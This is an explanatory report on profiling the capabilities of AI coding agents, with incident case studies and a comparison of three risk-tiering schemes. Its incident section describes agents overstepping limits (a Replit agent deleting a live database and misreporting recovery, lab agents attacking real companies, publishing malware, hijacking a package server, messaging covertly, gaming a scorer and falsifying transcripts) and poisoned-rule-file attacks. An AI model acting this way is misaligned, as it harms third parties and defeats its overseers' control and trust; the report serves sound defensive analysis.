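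A repository shows only part of the configuration, however. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), developers commit a file of team rules to the repository, but keep personal overrides and saved approvals in a local file that they don't commit. Settings for all of a user's projects are in the home folder. Developers set Copilot's MCP connections on GitHub's website, which leaves no file in the repository. The low counts for MCP are therefore poor evidence that few people use it. Similarly, Galster and colleagues found no stored memory from Claude Code's sub-agents, but there could be some on developers' own machines.

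UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) draws on 18,470 of Claude Code's local settings files found on GitHub. It reports that one in five developers let agents perform high-risk actions without human oversight. These files reflect what people allow in practice better than instruction files do, because they include approvals that developers saved while working. But the files are meant to stay private, and developers who published them may be less careful than most. Each file also covers only one project, so a developer with several could be counted more than once. UpGuard sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a high number.

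#### Written rules and enforced rules

Developers often put security rules in the instruction file. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, checked how many of these rules Claude Code could enforce. A program searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 sentences and lines with words such as "never" or "must". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules, then judged whether a built-in control, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting, could enforce the whole rule without extra code. Two security practitioners checked a sample without seeing the model's answers.

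Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no match because no built-in control can detect a secret in a commit. The percentages cover only the rules that were extracted, and the extraction missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files.

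Yan measured whether a control exists, not whether the developer had switched it on. Some teams may also enforce a rule with a hook or a separate secret scanner, which the study did not count as built-in. But a reader of CLAUDE.md can't tell which rules are enforced. If the shop's file says "never touch customer data", the profile should record that as an instruction to the model and still list the database under access if the agent has the key.

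### Published skills

Developers can also install skills written by strangers. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, collected all 40,285 skills listed on one public marketplace on February 5, 2026, up from 2,179 twenty days earlier. Nearly half of the collected skills shared a name with another listing, so the total overstates the number of different skills.

To rate the risk, the researchers gave a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the name, description and main instruction file of each skill. It assigned the highest level that applied under a worst-case reading:

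| Level | Meaning | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Safe, such as reading public information | 54% |
| L1 | Privacy risk, such as reading private data | 5% |
| L2 | Moderate risk, such as editing documents or sending messages | 30% |
| L3 | Critical risk, such as running any command, handling passwords or making destructive changes | 9% |

Software engineering skills made up more than half of the marketplace, and 14% of them were at L3. The 9% of all skills at L3 is the study's closest approximation to the share that can run code. It is inexact because L3 also includes skills that handle credentials or move money, and a skill that runs a few fixed commands might be at L2.

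One model rated all the skills, and it read each skill's main instruction file but not any scripts in the same folder. It could therefore give a low rating to a skill with bland instructions and a harmful script. The level also doesn't account for the agent that loads the skill, which affects how much damage the skill can do. An L3 skill that restarts servers does nothing in set-up A, which has no shell, but could take the shop offline in set-up C. A listing doesn't show that anyone uses the skill, either. Web search skills were 1.4% of the listings but had by far the most installations on average. A profile should list the skills installed in the deployment and what each could do with that agent's access.

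### Pull requests and human review

Many teams rely on a colleague to review an agent's pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code. Agents already write many of these requests. AIDev, a public dataset described by Galster and colleagues, contains 932,791 pull requests written by five agents.

How often maintainers accept coding agents' pull requests depends on the kind of work. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) summarises an analysis of 7,156 pull requests in which maintainers accepted documentation changes more often than new features, and no agent was best at everything. It also covers a study in which maintainers accepted most of Claude Code's pull requests, but often after people had revised them substantially. A merge rate therefore overstates how often the agent's own version was good enough.

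The evidence on review in open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found much more review in the AI-related repositories of 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests there, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use.

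That gap disappears when each contributor's weight is taken into account, which suggests that a few prolific people cause it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than other people's.

#### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

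| | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output per developer by a factor of 1.46. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

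Because the volume of pull requests also grew, the fall from 89% to 68% means that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold, if the 89% applies to the same starting period. The number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, so people were reviewing more in total but not keeping up with the growth in volume.

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written changes more than other changes. Among pull requests of similar size from the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Lack of time is a more likely explanation for the decline in review than carelessness about AI, so telling reviewers to be more careful would probably not restore this safeguard.

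The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and merge rates fell only a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Teams revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and insecure code that works correctly may go unnoticed. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output. A small firm with few reviewers could still run short of review capacity sooner.

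A team that says a person reviews all changes should check this against its own records. It could count how many of its last fifty merged pull requests had a human comment, although a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the change. The profile should also record whether the repository's settings require a person to approve each merge or allow an automatic reviewer to do it.

### Recording the settings in force

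Suppose the developer in set-up B tires of approving test runs and tells Claude Code, in manual mode, to allow all Python commands from now on. The profile's entry "Shell commands: yes, after a person approves each one" is now false, although neither the vendor's documentation nor the shared repository has changed. A colleague working on the same repository may still see every approval prompt, so one profile can't cover both of them unless the shop fixes the settings centrally.

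Whoever fills in the profile should check the developer's machine as well as the repository. In Claude Code, the /permissions command lists the allow, ask and deny rules. The profile should include those rules, the starting mode for sessions, the sandbox setting and the date of the check, since one saved approval can make the profile out of date.

Deny rules are more durable than prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the harness evaluates them before any ask or allow rules, so a developer's allow rule can't override a deny rule set for the team. To ensure that set-up B never runs "git push" directly, the shop should deny that command in the team's settings. It would still have to keep the push credentials out of the agent's reach, because a Python script could push another way.

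## Incidents and the capabilities they involved

A broad allow rule causes harm only when an agent runs something harmful under it. Nine cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how this happens. Four involve products that customers were using. In the other five, a laboratory was testing its own model with the commercial safeguards reduced or switched off, so they are weaker evidence about a product the online shop could buy.

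### Products in customers' hands

#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system, and according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. But the agent could run commands on the live database from the development environment. The agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which cites Lemkin's posts.

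The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Lemkin did get his data back, so the lasting loss seems to have been small. The agent also explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked" at empty query results. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause because the model had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

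Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, which would have prevented this deletion. He also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. The freeze was an instruction to the model, like most of the security rules that Yan found in CLAUDE.md files, and nothing in the harness enforced it.

Accidents of this kind can also happen outside production systems. Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog that, a few days later, Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was just experimenting with it.

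#### Poisoned rule files and editor settings

Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 security disclosures about the files around an agent. Both concern weaknesses that researchers found rather than break-ins with known victims.

In March, Pillar Security disclosed the **Rules File Backdoor**, in which an attacker hides instructions in a configuration file using Unicode characters that people can't see. When a developer asks Copilot or Cursor for ordinary code, the assistant reads the file, and the hidden instructions influence the code it writes. The attack only requires the assistant to read one file and a person to accept the code, so even set-up A is exposed. Having a colleague review the file wouldn't help much because they can't see the characters either. A program that rejects such characters before the file reaches the model would be a better boundary.

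In December, the researcher Ari Marzouk gave the name **IDEsaster** to more than 30 vulnerabilities he had found across more than ten AI coding tools. (An IDE is the editor in which programmers write and run code.) Some let an attacker run code on the developer's machine, for example by manipulating the editor's settings. The editor acts on its settings files, so an agent that may edit files but not run commands can sometimes get a command run by changing a setting. Making those files read-only to the agent would close that route, much as Codex's default sandbox protects its own configuration folder.

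#### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had manipulated Claude Code into conducting espionage. According to Liu and colleagues, the operation had roughly 30 targets around the world, and the agent carried out about 80–90% of it autonomously. The first figure counts targets rather than confirmed losses, and the second doesn't show how much the group could have done without an agent.

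The agent's important capabilities were network access and the ability to work for long periods without human supervision. Restricting either in a company's capability profile would not have prevented the attack, because such a profile covers only the company's own agents, and the attackers deployed this one and chose its settings. Limits had to come from the vendor, which can refuse requests or close accounts, or from the targets' own defences.

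### Agents under test at a laboratory

#### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, as part of an evaluation, OpenAI gave an internal agent a research question about public medical spending in Australia. The agent had internet access and, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then turned to the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

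There it found a flaw that let anyone run commands on the server through the public reporting page without logging in. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. ITPro reports that the exposed data included unpublished aggregate statistics, and that the portal holds no individual records. According to bzh.life's Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had met clear refusals and looked for ways around them.

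A list of permitted websites might not have prevented this, since a list for this task would include a government statistics portal. A ban on posting to public forums would not have prevented it either. Preventing it would have required the agent to work from stored copies of the pages, with no way to send anything to the live server.

#### Three companies breached in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases with the same cause. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds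 to its public products.

- **A shared name.** The fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and extracted credentials. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **A booby-trapped package.** Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It opened an email account, used that to register with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published malware under the missing name. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
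- **A wide scan.** An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials from an exposed debug page. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Cutting the network connection would have prevented all three incidents without relying on the agent to judge whether it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably also have kept Claude off the internet. This is less certain, because GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked an outside target in AISI's simulation after receiving such a statement. Mythos 5 had considered that PyPI might be real and written that publishing the package would then be wrong, but it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

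#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit known weaknesses in software. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents typically had a shell, Python and a way to install packages, but no direct internet connection. Packages came from an internal server running Artifactory, and many agents shared one credential for it. OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyber misuse and let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model trained to be highly persistent.

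The package server was the way out, and the attack developed over several weeks:

1. From late June, agents used the shared credential and an unknown flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators. They also exchanged messages through the server. On July 4 their traffic overloaded it and it stopped working.
2. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the paths the agents had used, and resumed the tests on July 7.
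3. On July 8, agents began writing messages to one another in the names of folders on the server. Some used the server to reach the internet.
4. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.
5. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset built so that Hugging Face's servers disclosed their own credentials when they processed it. Others extended this until they could run commands there.

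By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already believed that their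 tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Several boundaries were missing. A package server that was read-only for agents and had no internet connection would have blocked the route they took. People could also have stopped the tests earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

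OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments that come close to a controlled test. Running the evaluation with the commercial Codex harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If these results hold up, the harness matters a great deal, but the experiments changed the harness and the system prompt together, so their effects can't be separated. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory.

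### Capabilities by incident

The table lists what contributed to the harm or, for the two disclosures, to the weakness. A dash means the capability had no clear role in the accounts above, though the agent may still have had it.

| Case | Shell | Files | Git or packages | Network | Credentials | Memory | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran database commands | – | – | – | Access to live database | – | No approval enforced |
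| Rules File Backdoor | – | Read a poisoned file | – | – | – | Rule file persists | – |
| IDEsaster | In some cases | Changed editor settings | – | – | – | – | – |
| GTG-1002 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | For most of the work |
| Medicare portal | – | – | – | Yes | None needed | – | Yes |
| Anthropic: shared name | Yes | – | – | Yes, by mistake | Taken during the run | – | Yes |
| Anthropic: package | Yes | – | Published a package | Yes, by mistake | Taken during the run | – | Yes |
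| Anthropic: wide scan | Yes | – | – | Yes, by mistake | Taken during the run | – | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Package server, private repositories | Obtained by the agents | One issued, others found | Notes on the package server | Yes |

In the last four cases, the agents had a shell, a network connection and credentials, and nobody approved their commands. In all four, the agents found the important credentials while working. A profile that listed only the credentials they had been given would have shown none for Anthropic's agents and one package-server login for OpenAI's. The credentials entry should therefore also cover credentials the agent could find, which depend on the files and networks it can search.

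The network entry would also have been wrong, because in each of these four cases the agent was supposed to have no internet access. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake. It might not have exposed OpenAI's, since the direct connection was blocked. Whoever fills in the profile also has to ask which internal services the agent can reach, and what those services can reach.

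The Replit incident is the closest case to set-up C at the online shop, where the agent has a production key and nobody to ask. Giving the agent a copy of the order database instead of the production key would prevent a similar deletion and still let it do most of its overnight coding.

#### The part played by memory

None of the nine cases clearly involved a product's memory feature, but stored text mattered in two. The rule file in Pillar Security's disclosure affects every session that loads it. In the Hugging Face case, agents used the package server as a substitute for memory. On July 19, agents running a different model found a signing key and forging code that earlier activity had left there, and used them to regain administrator access.

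OpenAI found that during training, agents sometimes wrote notes into shared systems as external memory, and other agents came across them. Such notes remain even if each session starts with a fresh context window. After an incident, someone has to clean every place the agent could write to, as well as the agent's own notes.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports almost never include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Nobody has published how many Replit users gave the agent access to a live database that month and lost nothing. Anthropic's review is a partial exception. It found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many actually had an open connection. AISI, which deliberately left the connection open on a hard task, had 10 affected runs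 in 122. Neither figure is an accident rate for ordinary coding. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly notes that two disclosures in nine days, from OpenAI and Anthropic, don't establish an industry pattern.

Disclosure is also selective because it depends on who looks for incidents. The two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would examine why government systems missed the breach. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of runs, had documented it internally by August 12, and emailed the agency on September 10. A laboratory can search its transcripts months later, but a small company may have none, so its accidents are less likely to become case reports unless, like Lemkin's, they are obvious and the victim posts about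 them.

The same selection affects claims about which case came first. bzh.life mentions a report that Google's Gemini reached three real companies' systems during a test in May 2026, and calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but nobody outside the company knew about them until July.

Incident registers don't solve this, because they largely collect what others have already published. For example, the AI Incident Database lists The Register's article under the Replit case. In the OECD's incident monitor, an AI system wrote the summary for the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Several entries or articles about one incident may all go back to a single company's account.

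Even the independent investigation of the Hugging Face case had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour.

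Reproducing the behaviour matters because people judge only afterwards which capability to blame. Khoo and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from the agent, its tools or resources, or manipulation by an outsider. The Hugging Face attack fits the first category because the agents cheated, and the second because Artifactory had flaws. Someone could equally blame the impossible tasks, or the training that had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Removing any one of these might have prevented the attack, or the agents might have found another way, as they did after OpenAI's repairs on July 5 and 6. Anthropic calls its own cases closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure. That reading is reasonable for a connection left open by mistake, but much less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 knew the target was real.

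## How organisations turn a capability profile into a risk tier

A company has to judge how dangerous a coding agent is before deploying it, without an incident to trace back to a capability. It often has many agents to assess and little time for each. Several organisations have published fixed procedures that turn a description of an agent into a risk tier or a list of safeguards.

Two of these procedures are called ARC. Liu and colleagues published the TrustX version for the Responsible AI Institute in July 2026, and Khoo and colleagues wrote the other for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. A third, CBRA, comes from *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The three differ most in how much of the capability profile affects the result.

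### TrustX: the highest of twelve scores

An assessor who uses TrustX on a coding assistant goes through these steps:

1. She ticks which of 20 capabilities the assistant has.
2. She picks one of four deployment models: autocomplete, an agent that edits files, an agent that works through long tasks alone, or an agent connected to production systems.
3. She chooses an autonomy level on the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues.
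4. She scores twelve dimensions of risk from 1 to 3.
5. She ticks any of 20 risk factors specific to coding assistants, such as production access, leaked credentials and modes that bypass permissions.

Only the autonomy level and the twelve scores are used to calculate the risk tier. The 20 capabilities, mostly functions, are background for the assessor, and the deployment model helps her check the autonomy level. In the general version of TrustX, the checklist of risk factors affects which safeguards the assessor sees but not the tier. Liu and colleagues describe no change to this for coding assistants.

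An assistant with all 20 capabilities and one with none therefore get the same tier if their other answers match. This limits the harm from a poor list, but it also means that shell access affects the tier only if the assessor considers it when scoring something broader, such as action authority. The Institute also offers the scheme as an interactive website and plans to keep revising it, so the items there may eventually differ from the published ones.

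The table applies the twelve dimensions to the online shop. Set-up A has the scores that Liu and colleagues give their own autocomplete example. The scores for B and C are one interpretation of the rubric.

| Dimension | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
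| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user | Whole enterprise or the public | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 3 |
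| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Builds up across sessions | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | | | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.58 |
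| **Tier** | | | 2 | 2 | 3 |

#### What the tier rule does

The rule has three parts:

- **Tier 1 (low):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2 (medium):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Tier 3 (high):** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

The tier is the highest of the twelve scores unless the autonomy level raises it. Liu and colleagues keep the average because they think it separates medium from low, but it never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or above.

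An agent that is "borderline" between low and medium also moves up to Tier 2 if it works at autonomy level 3 or 4. No set of scores lies between all ones and a single two, so "borderline" presumably refers to an agent with all ones.

Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations. One is in Tier 1, 4,095 are in Tier 2, and the other 99.2% are in Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but Tier 3 is also the most common result in the worked examples. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3 and none are in Tier 1.

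The table of deployment models lists Tier 1 as the expected result for the autocomplete tool, but the calculation gives Tier 2 because the tool keeps context during a session and reads confidential source code. Few companies make their code public, so a coding assistant at work will almost never qualify for Tier 1, however else the company restricts it.

Suppose the shop now lets the assistant in set-up A keep notes between sessions. It still only suggests code, but long-term memory scores 3 for persistence, so the assistant moves to Tier 3, the same tier as an unattended agent with the key to the live database. Tier 3 safeguards include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may include board approval.

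#### The case for strictness

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too strict. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with a large gain in clinical efficiency. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They add that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products that ignore governance won't survive once the guidelines become binding law.

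The argument against averaging is right. In the example of a decision support system, the average is only 1.42 even though the system may handle regulated medical or financial data. But the argument doesn't show that a high score on any one of the twelve dimensions should be enough to put an agent in the top tier. Long-term memory, for example, can hold a note that a developer prefers short function names or a planted instruction to send order reports to a stranger. The harm depends on what the agent can do with what it remembers, which the rule ignores.

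Strict tiering also causes practical problems. If a small company needs board approval for an autocomplete tool that keeps notes, somebody will be tempted to enter "none" under memory. And when most agents are in Tier 3, a security team can no longer use the tier to decide which one to look at first.

### GovTech: capabilities select the risks

In GovTech's scheme the capability list does real work. Khoo and colleagues define 13 capabilities, such as code execution, internet access and system management, and keep a register of risks attached to each. The register also contains baseline risks for every system, which come from its model, tools, instructions and memory, and from its design. The assessment goes like this:

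1. The development team declares the system's capabilities.
2. The register supplies the risks for those capabilities, plus the baseline risks.
3. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, given how the organisation will use the system.
4. It drops the risks that fall short of the organisation's threshold. The rest are "relevant".
5. It adopts or adapts the controls that the register lists for each relevant risk.
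6. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The scheme produces a list of relevant risks and their controls, not an overall tier. The controls come in three levels. Teams must adopt "cardinal" controls as they are, should adopt or adapt "standard" ones, and should consider "best practice" ones for high-risk systems. The scheme does not define a high-risk system, so an organisation that wants a tier has to derive one itself, for example from the number or severity of the relevant risks.

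#### The Vibe Coder

The worked example is a hypothetical product that lets people without technical skills build web apps by describing them. The agent writes the code, runs it, and deploys the app to a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. Its seven capabilities give 48 applicable risks, of which 25 are relevant.

One of the 25 risks is that the agent overwrites or deletes database tables or files. Khoo and colleagues give it an impact of 3, because the app never reaches production, and a likelihood of 4, because Replit's agent had already done this. Both scores meet the company's threshold of 3, so the risk stays on the list. The controls include withholding write access unless it is strictly necessary, requiring a person's approval for destructive changes, and keeping old versions of files so that someone can restore them.

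The count of 48 doesn't match the register printed with the paper, which has only 46 risks, including some for capabilities the Vibe Coder lacks. Counting from that register gives 37. The paper's other example, a research agent, has 38 risks in the text but 28 by the same count. Its listed risks include numbers 53 and 54, which aren't in the printed register, so the totals probably come from a longer version of the register. This doesn't undermine the method, but the total depends on how finely the register divides the risks, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is.

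The number of relevant risks also depends on the threshold. The research agent has only 10, partly because its hypothetical company ignores any risk with a likelihood below 4.

#### The shop's set-ups

In the printed register, 30 risks apply to set-up A, 33 to B and 36 to C. The figure for A assumes that the assessor ticks code execution and file management because the assistant writes code and reads files, even though it doesn't run code or change files. If she leaves them out, the list for A omits insecure code and hostile text in files, two of the main risks of a suggestion tool.

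The totals are close because 18 baseline risks apply to every system, so most of the difference between the set-ups has to come from the scores. The table shows five of the risks, each with an illustrative impact and likelihood. Risks relevant at the Vibe Coder's threshold are in bold.

| Risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces or runs vulnerable code | **4, 3** | **4, 3** | **4, 4** |
| Overwrites or deletes data | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | **5, 4** |
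| Exposes sensitive data | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | **5, 3** |
| Obeys instructions in files or data | 2, 3 | **3, 3** | **5, 4** |
| Acts on poisoned memory | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | **4, 3** |
| **Relevant** | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With the research agent's threshold, A and B would have no relevant risks among these five and C would have three. A leak of every customer's orders would no longer be on C's list because its likelihood is only 3. An organisation can therefore shorten its list of required controls by changing the threshold, without changing the agent.

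The two published versions of the threshold also differ. In the paper, a risk must reach separate limits for impact and likelihood. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a guide to the same scheme, multiplies the two scores and keeps a risk only if the product is higher than 9. This reduces 35 risks to six in its example of a fact-checking agent. The difference matters most for rare disasters. If the shop gives deletion in set-up C an impact of 5 but a likelihood of only 2, the product is 10 and the risk stays. The paper's rule, with both limits at 3, would drop it. For a live database, the product seems the better choice, though it would drop hostile instructions from B's list because their score (3 × 3) is only 9.

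### CBRA: four factors multiplied

The Cloud Security Alliance starts from the worst outcome if a system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. The assessor scores four factors and multiplies them:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × access permissions × impact radius

Two of the factors, autonomy and access permissions, come almost straight from a capability profile. Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Impact radius is the greatest plausible harm from one failure, much the same as blast radius. The shop's scores might be:

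| Factor | Meaning of low (1) | Meaning of high (3) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A convenience | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomy | Recommends, and a person reviews | Chains tools, starts jobs, adapts between sessions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access permissions | Narrow, read-only, nothing sensitive | Writes to production or changes policies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
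| Impact radius | Isolation and easy rollback limit the damage | Damage spreads fast and is hard to undo | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Product** | | | 1 | 8 | 81 |

Safeguards such as enforced approvals, sandboxes and action logs lower the autonomy score, and short-lived credentials lower the access score. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the method, favours multiplying the factors because a small improvement in one can cut the total considerably. Lowering any factor from 3 to 2 cuts the total by a third, and lowering it to 1 cuts the total by two thirds.

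The full paper describes its scale as five-point but defines only low (1), medium (2) and high (3). Its example of a dangerous agent, one that can change access policies in production, has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a printed total of 48. Those scores multiply to 54, and no four scores from 1 to 3 can multiply to 48.

More seriously, the paper has no numerical boundaries between the tiers. It describes low, medium and high risk in words, with examples. A code-generation assistant for software that isn't safety-critical is rated low risk because developers review and test its suggestions, and set-up A fits that example. Set-up C fits the description of high risk if losing the orders could ruin the shop. Set-up B's score of 8 could be low or medium, so the assessor has to decide from the descriptions.

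The tier then determines how many of the more than 240 controls in the Alliance's catalogue the organisation applies. A low-risk system needs a core subset, a medium-risk system most of them, and a high-risk system nearly all.

Multiplying also treats the labels as quantities. An agent with one high score and three low ones gets 3, and an agent with two medium scores and two low ones gets 4. If "high" counted as 5 instead of 3, the order would reverse, and the method gives no reason to prefer either value. As with averaging, low scores can offset a high one. The definition of impact radius gives some protection against this, because an agent with a high impact radius will usually need broad access or autonomy to cause that much harm, but the product then counts that access or autonomy twice.

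The Alliance advises keeping the four scores along with the total, because two systems with the same total can be dangerous in different ways. Keeping them solves more of these problems than any change to the formula would.

### The three results compared

Two variations on the shop's set-ups show where the methods give different results. In the first, the assistant in A keeps notes. In the second, the agent in C still works alone at night and keeps notes, but it has a test database with invented customers instead of the production key, and a person reviews its changes before they go live.

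| | A | A with notes | B | C restricted | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustX: tier | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| CBRA: product, from 1 to 81 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 81 |
| GovTech: relevant risks out of the five | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Restricting C would prevent an accident like the one at Replit, but it wouldn't change the TrustX tier, because long-term memory and unattended work each score 3 by themselves. The shop would have to lower eight scores to leave Tier 3. A manager who looks only at the tier therefore has no reason to take away the production key. In CBRA the same restriction cuts the score by 70%, and in GovTech's scheme it removes data deletion and exposure from the list of risks.

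CBRA and GovTech's scheme rank the five arrangements in nearly the same order. This agreement is weak support for either, because both rows are based on the same judgements.

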